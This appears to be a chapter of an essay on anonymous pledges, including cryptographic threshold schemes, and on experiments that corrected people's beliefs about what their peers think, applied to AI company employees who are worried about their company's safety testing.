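Cryptography can reduce the need for trust. A design that Callisto published in 2018 uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. When a student names an attacker, the software turns that person's identity into a secret line and submits one point on it. A single point could belong to any number of lines, so it reveals nothing. If another student names the same attacker, her software submits a different point on the same line. The two points reveal the line, which contains the key that decrypts both reports.

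A pledge that needs 31 names could use a curve that takes 31 points to reconstruct. Each employee would receive one point and would sign by submitting it with their encrypted name. The names would stay unreadable until the 31st point was submitted, when all of them could be decrypted. Somebody would still have to create the curve, hand out the points and destroy their own copy.

Encryption doesn't protect signers against fake signatures. If 20 employees have signed, a manager who invents 11 more can trigger the pledge and expose the 20. The organizer must therefore check that each signer is a real employee, and the random codes described earlier for surveys could do this without recording who used which code. Even then, a few real employees could sign insincerely at a manager's request. A signer who worries about that should require well over the number of signatures she would otherwise accept.

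### When a drive falls short

A conditional pledge that falls short of its threshold protects the people who signed, but it may discourage everyone else. In the team of 100, where 60 people are worried but the average guess is that 15 are, a pledge that needs 31 signatures might get only 22 because the other worried people missed the email or distrusted the organizer. If the whole team knows about the drive, its failure will seem to confirm that few people are worried.

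How much a failed drive should change people's minds depends on how likely it was to succeed if worry were common. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 50% chance that worry is common in her team. If a careless drive would succeed 40% of the time when worry is common and 2% of the time when it is rare, its failure should lower her estimate to 38%. If a well-run drive would succeed 90% of the time when worry is common and the same 2% when it is rare, its failure should lower her estimate to 9%. If worry really is common, a failed drive therefore does the most damage when people were sure it would succeed.

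Showing a running total makes matters worse if signatures come in slowly at first. If only four of 31 people have signed after two weeks, colleagues will conclude that hardly anyone cares, and managers will conclude that they can relax. Hiding the total avoids this, but it also removes the encouragement people would get from seeing that 28 had signed.

An organizer can lower the risk by first surveying the staff anonymously and choosing a threshold that enough of them say they would accept. Inviting people privately also helps, because fewer people will notice if the pledge fails. But private invitations can miss employees who would have signed, and anyone invited could tell the boss.

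## What happens when people learn what others think

Surveys, forums and pledges can show employees how worried their colleagues are, but employees who learn this may not act differently. Researchers have tested whether learning what peers think changes what people do, by telling some people and not others and then comparing the two groups. These experiments were about beer, jobs, protest marches and electricity rather than AI, and their results were mixed.

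### An hour of discussion at Princeton

Prentice and Miller had found that Princeton students overestimated how comfortable their peers were with campus drinking. Schroeder and Prentice tested whether students would drink less if they knew about this error. At the start of the academic year, 452 first-year students attended one-hour group sessions, where they watched a short video of social scenes involving alcohol and then talked for 20 minutes. In some groups, an older student described the survey results and asked why people misjudged one another. The other groups discussed how to make responsible personal decisions about drinking.

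Four to six months later, 143 of the students reported how much they drank. Those who had discussed the misjudgment averaged 3.1 drinks a week, compared with about five for the others. With so few students, the true difference could be between almost nothing and nearly four drinks a week.

By the follow-up, students in both kinds of group thought the average student was less comfortable with drinking than they had thought in September. The change was about the same size in each, so corrected estimates don't seem to explain the effect of discussing the misjudgment. Schroeder and Prentice suggest that this discussion weakened the norm instead. The link between students' drinking and their view of the average student depended on how much they feared disapproval, but only in the groups that discussed personal decisions. Knowing that some of their peers had doubts may have been enough to make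 students who feared disapproval feel less bound by the norm.

The experiment had no group that skipped the discussions, because university officials thought it wrong to leave anyone out. Without such a group, the experiment can't rule out that the talk about personal decisions raised drinking. An earlier campus survey doesn't settle this, because its averages of 5.4 drinks for men and 3.0 for women fall between those of the two groups.

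### Campus campaigns

Many colleges wanted something cheaper than discussion groups, so they used posters and advertisements to tell students how much their peers really drank. By 2002, nearly half of the 746 American colleges in a Harvard survey had adopted this approach in some form (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2007, *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*). Some studies of these campaigns found that drinking fell, some found no substantial change, and a few found that it rose.

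In *Social norms information for alcohol misuse in university and college students* (2015), Foxcroft, Moreira and colleagues reviewed the trials for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. At follow-ups of four months or more, they found only small effects on binge drinking and on the amount students drank. They judged these effects too small to matter for policy or practice, and could not rule out that biased studies had produced them.

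The review is stronger evidence against personal feedback than against posters. *New Meta-Analysis of Social Norms Interventions* (2015), a post on a website devoted to the social norms approach, pointed out that a version of the review from earlier that year included only three studies of marketing campaigns. Most of the other trials tested telling individual students how their drinking compared with the norm.

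Some campaigns may also have failed because students ignored or disbelieved them. *Misperceiving the college drinking norm and related problems*, a nationwide American study, found relatively few schools where students who had seen prevention information had a less exaggerated idea of campus drinking. Those schools had less high-risk drinking than the rest, though this is only a correlation. We can't learn what correcting a false belief would do from a campaign that leaves the belief in place.

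Results from other areas of health are similarly uneven. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) combined randomized trials from developed countries. Some interventions worked, but according to the University of Innsbruck, Flecke said researchers still needed to learn whether they did so by giving people information, by correcting a misperception, or simply through visibility and repetition.

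Most posters also describe what students do, whereas Schroeder and Prentice's groups discussed how students feel. Similarly, a count of safety reports shows what people do, while a survey can show how many of them are worried.

### Working wives in Riyadh

The clearest success comes from Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly had the final say over whether their wives worked. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 and put them in sessions of 30. The men in each session came from the same area of Riyadh, and the average man knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many others in their session had agreed.

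The researchers then told half of the men the true number. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Of the uninformed men, 23% chose the app, compared with 32% of the informed men. The increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbors' support. Their sign-up rate rose from 21% to about 33%, while the information made no difference among the others.

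Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men. Among informed men, 16% said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of uninformed men. The share who said their wives had interviewed for one was 6% among informed men and 1% among uninformed men. Informed men also still gave higher estimates of their neighbors' support. Slightly more of their wives had jobs, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

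These later results rely on what husbands said, and a man who has just learned that his neighbors approve of working wives may be more willing to say that his own wife is looking for work. A second experiment avoids that problem. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or, for 20% more pay, interviewing them in malls. It told a random group of the women that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women's work outside the home. The share who chose the malls rose from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up there, according to company records, rose from 15% to 26%.

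*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a study of students at King Saud University, largely reproduced the underestimate. Answers to three other questions, about how women's work affects the family, showed markedly different patterns, so the Riyadh result may not extend even to closely related opinions.

Conditions in Riyadh were favorable for correcting men's beliefs about what others thought. Most men already supported women's work, fear of disapproval was holding some of them back, and the figure they were shown came from people they knew. They could also sign up without anyone else's cooperation.

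### The march that students left to others

In Hong Kong, correcting people's beliefs had the opposite effect. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with students at one university before the democracy march of July 1, 2016. A week before the march, the researchers asked students whether they planned to go and what share of the other participants they thought were planning to go. The true share was 17%. The day before the march, the researchers gave this figure to a randomly chosen two-thirds of the students, and two weeks after it they asked who had gone.

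| Student's earlier guess | Marched without learning the true figure | Marched after learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more people were planning to than they had expected, and more likely when they learned that fewer were. Only 37 of the 1,234 students marched, so a few individuals could change these percentages a lot, and the drop in the first row is borderline significant. Still, the pattern appeared in two separate groups. It is also the opposite of what would have happened if students had wanted to please the researchers, a common worry with such experiments, or had taken a large turnout as a sign that the cause was good.

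Cantoni and colleagues found hints of three reasons why students might stay home when they expect a larger march. A protest needs a certain number of people to succeed, so a student may stay home if enough others are going. The students also thought the government was more likely to crack down on a larger march. Finally, joining a small march is a stronger signal of a person's convictions. Students who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they had expected had more ideologically extreme friends than other marchers did.

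Economists call actions strategic complements when one person's action makes it more worthwhile for others to act, and strategic substitutes when it makes it less worthwhile. The actions of Granovetter's rioters and Kuran's revolutionaries are complements because each participant is safer when more people join. The Hong Kong students acted as if their actions were substitutes.

The same action can be both. In the earlier example, ten people all benefit if at least three of them act, so one person's action decides the outcome only if exactly two of the other nine act. The probability of that is 6% if each of the nine has a 5% chance of acting, 30% if each has a 20% chance, and 2% if each has a 60% chance. As a person learns that the others are more likely to act, their own action therefore becomes more likely to decide the outcome at first, and then much less likely. If acting alone is also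 dangerous, the added safety of acting with others may outweigh that later drop.

Cantoni and colleagues think substitution, where people stay home because they expect others to protest, is more likely in long-running movements under governments that tolerate some protest. They think complementarity, where people join because they expect others to, is more likely in a single confrontation that will either topple a dictator or crush the opposition. An ordinary disagreement about model testing resembles the long-running movement, while a letter threatening mass resignation resembles the single confrontation.

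### Talking about the climate and paying for it

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI than drinking is, because it combines a widely shared opinion with a problem no individual can solve. In *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. Our World in Data reports that the same people guessed, on average, that 43% of their compatriots would say so, and that people underestimated the figure in every country. The gap may partly reflect people overstating their willingness to give, since nobody had to pay.

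In an American survey experiment by Andre and coauthors (2024), correcting such beliefs encouraged climate-friendly behavior. But it had no significant effect on people's stated willingness to engage in political activism, according to *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies* (Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite, 2026).

Galdikiene and colleagues then compared a private action with a public one. They told about half of 1,587 Democrats and Republicans that 66% of registered voters supported a carbon tax. Guesses had averaged 61% but varied widely. People who learned the figure moved their estimates about 87% of the way toward it.

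Each participant then divided $10 between themselves and a group that lobbies for climate policies. Those who knew the figure gave $1.97 on average, and the others gave $2.19, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had guessed too low gave no more after learning the truth, while people who had guessed too high gave less.

The information did make people more willing to talk. They asked for less money to join a five-minute video call about climate policy with someone from their own party. The researchers eventually arranged a call between two of the willing participants, who both confirmed but didn't show up.

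### When a correction backfires

The drop in donations among people who had guessed too high is an example of the boomerang effect, in which people who were already doing more than the norm move back toward it. In the best-known case, Schultz and colleagues hung notes on the doors of 290 California households telling them how much electricity they and their average neighbor used. Over the next week, households that had used more than average cut their use by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, but those that had used less increased theirs by 0.89.

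For half of the households, the researchers also drew a happy face on the note if use was below average and a sad face if it was above. Thrifty households that received a happy face increased their use by only 0.24 kilowatt-hours, which could be due to chance. The pattern was similar at the final reading, about four weeks after the first note.

The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Every household got a note, so some of the change in electricity use may be ordinary fluctuation. For example, a family that was away during the first reading will use more electricity when it returns, whatever its neighbors do. The fairest test compares thrifty households whose notes had a happy face with those whose notes did not. In the published figures, the difference between these groups in the first week could easily be due to chance, but by the final reading it is just large enough to be convincing.

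### If AI staff are more worried than they think

Suppose an AI company with 1,000 employees publishes a survey in which 60% say they are worried about its testing, though employees had guessed, on average, that only 15% were. The Saudi experiment suggests that some worried employees would then do things they had avoided for fear of disapproval, such as objecting in a meeting. If the 9-point rise in sign-ups carried over, 90 more people would do something like this. That estimate is optimistic, because campus campaigns usually achieved much less, and the Saudi men had no boss who might punish them for signing up.

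The Hong Kong experiment suggests that other employees would make less effort themselves. An engineer might be more willing to sign a letter that 600 colleagues probably agree with, but less willing to spend a week documenting a flaw that any of them could document. The company could counter this by making one person on each team responsible for writing up the team's concerns.

The comparison with drinking fails because a student who wants to drink less can do so on her own and benefit whatever her friends do, while an engineer cannot slow a company alone. If she works more slowly, her manager can give the task to someone else, and if the whole company slows down, a rival may not. The Saudi results suggest a similar limit. The information clearly affected job applications, which couples controlled, but had no detectable effect on employment, which also depended on employers.

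A published survey could still affect a release indirectly. Managers would learn that most of the staff had doubts, and might fear resignations. Employees who had never thought about the tests might wonder what their colleagues had noticed. But people would probably change what they say first, and the company might change what it does much later or not at all.

### If they are less worried than they think

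Now suppose the average guess was 60% but only 15% are worried. The experiments conflict on what would happen. In the carbon-tax study, people gave less after learning that support was lower than they had thought. In Hong Kong, students were more likely to march after learning that turnout would be lower than they had thought. So some worried employees would probably fall silent, and others would decide they could no longer leave it to somebody else to object. Those who spoke up would most likely be people with strong convictions, which could make the remaining critics look more extreme.

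The happy face suggests a remedy, which is to also ask employees whether they want colleagues to raise safety concerns, and to publish the result next to the share who are worried. If 15% are worried but 85% want to hear from them, a worried engineer learns that she is in the minority and that most people would welcome her objection. This helps only if the 85% figure is accurate and managers act as though they agree.

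The comparison with electricity fails for a different reason. If 850 informed colleagues aren't worried, that is some evidence that a model is safe, whereas a neighbor's power bill is no evidence of how much electricity a household should use. A worried engineer who becomes less worried after reading the survey may therefore be reasoning well, and calling that a boomerang assumes that her original worry was right.

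A company or a campaign group might be tempted to publish only the survey results it likes. Employees would soon work out that an unpublished survey had produced unwelcome results. Before seeing the figures, whoever runs the survey should promise to release them.

### If they already have it right

When the average guess about what others think matches the truth, there is no pluralistic ignorance to correct, so the obvious prediction is that telling people the truth won't change their behavior. It didn't change the behavior of the Saudi men who had not underestimated their neighbors.

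The average guess can be accurate even when many individual guesses are wrong, though. The Hong Kong students guessed 15.8% on average, close to the true 17%, but most guessed too low and a large minority guessed too high. Learning the truth changed the two groups' turnout in opposite directions, so overall turnout hardly differed, at 3.1% with the information and 2.7% without it. A company could likewise receive as many complaints after a survey as before, but from different people.

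Publication might also matter in a way these experiments didn't test, because participants in both the Hong Kong and carbon-tax studies learned the figure individually, online. In the open-secret team, an announcement in front of the managers might allow someone to mention the worry, even though the number would surprise no one.

No published experiment has corrected AI employees' beliefs about one another, but a company could run one cheaply. The Institute for Gender and the Economy, discussing the Saudi study, suggested that employers experiment with how they report the results of staff attitude surveys. An AI company with 40 teams could pick 20 at random to hear the results two weeks early, then compare how many people in each half asked questions or reported concerns. Word would spread between teams, making the effect look smaller than it was. Two weeks would also be too short to show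 whether any change lasted.
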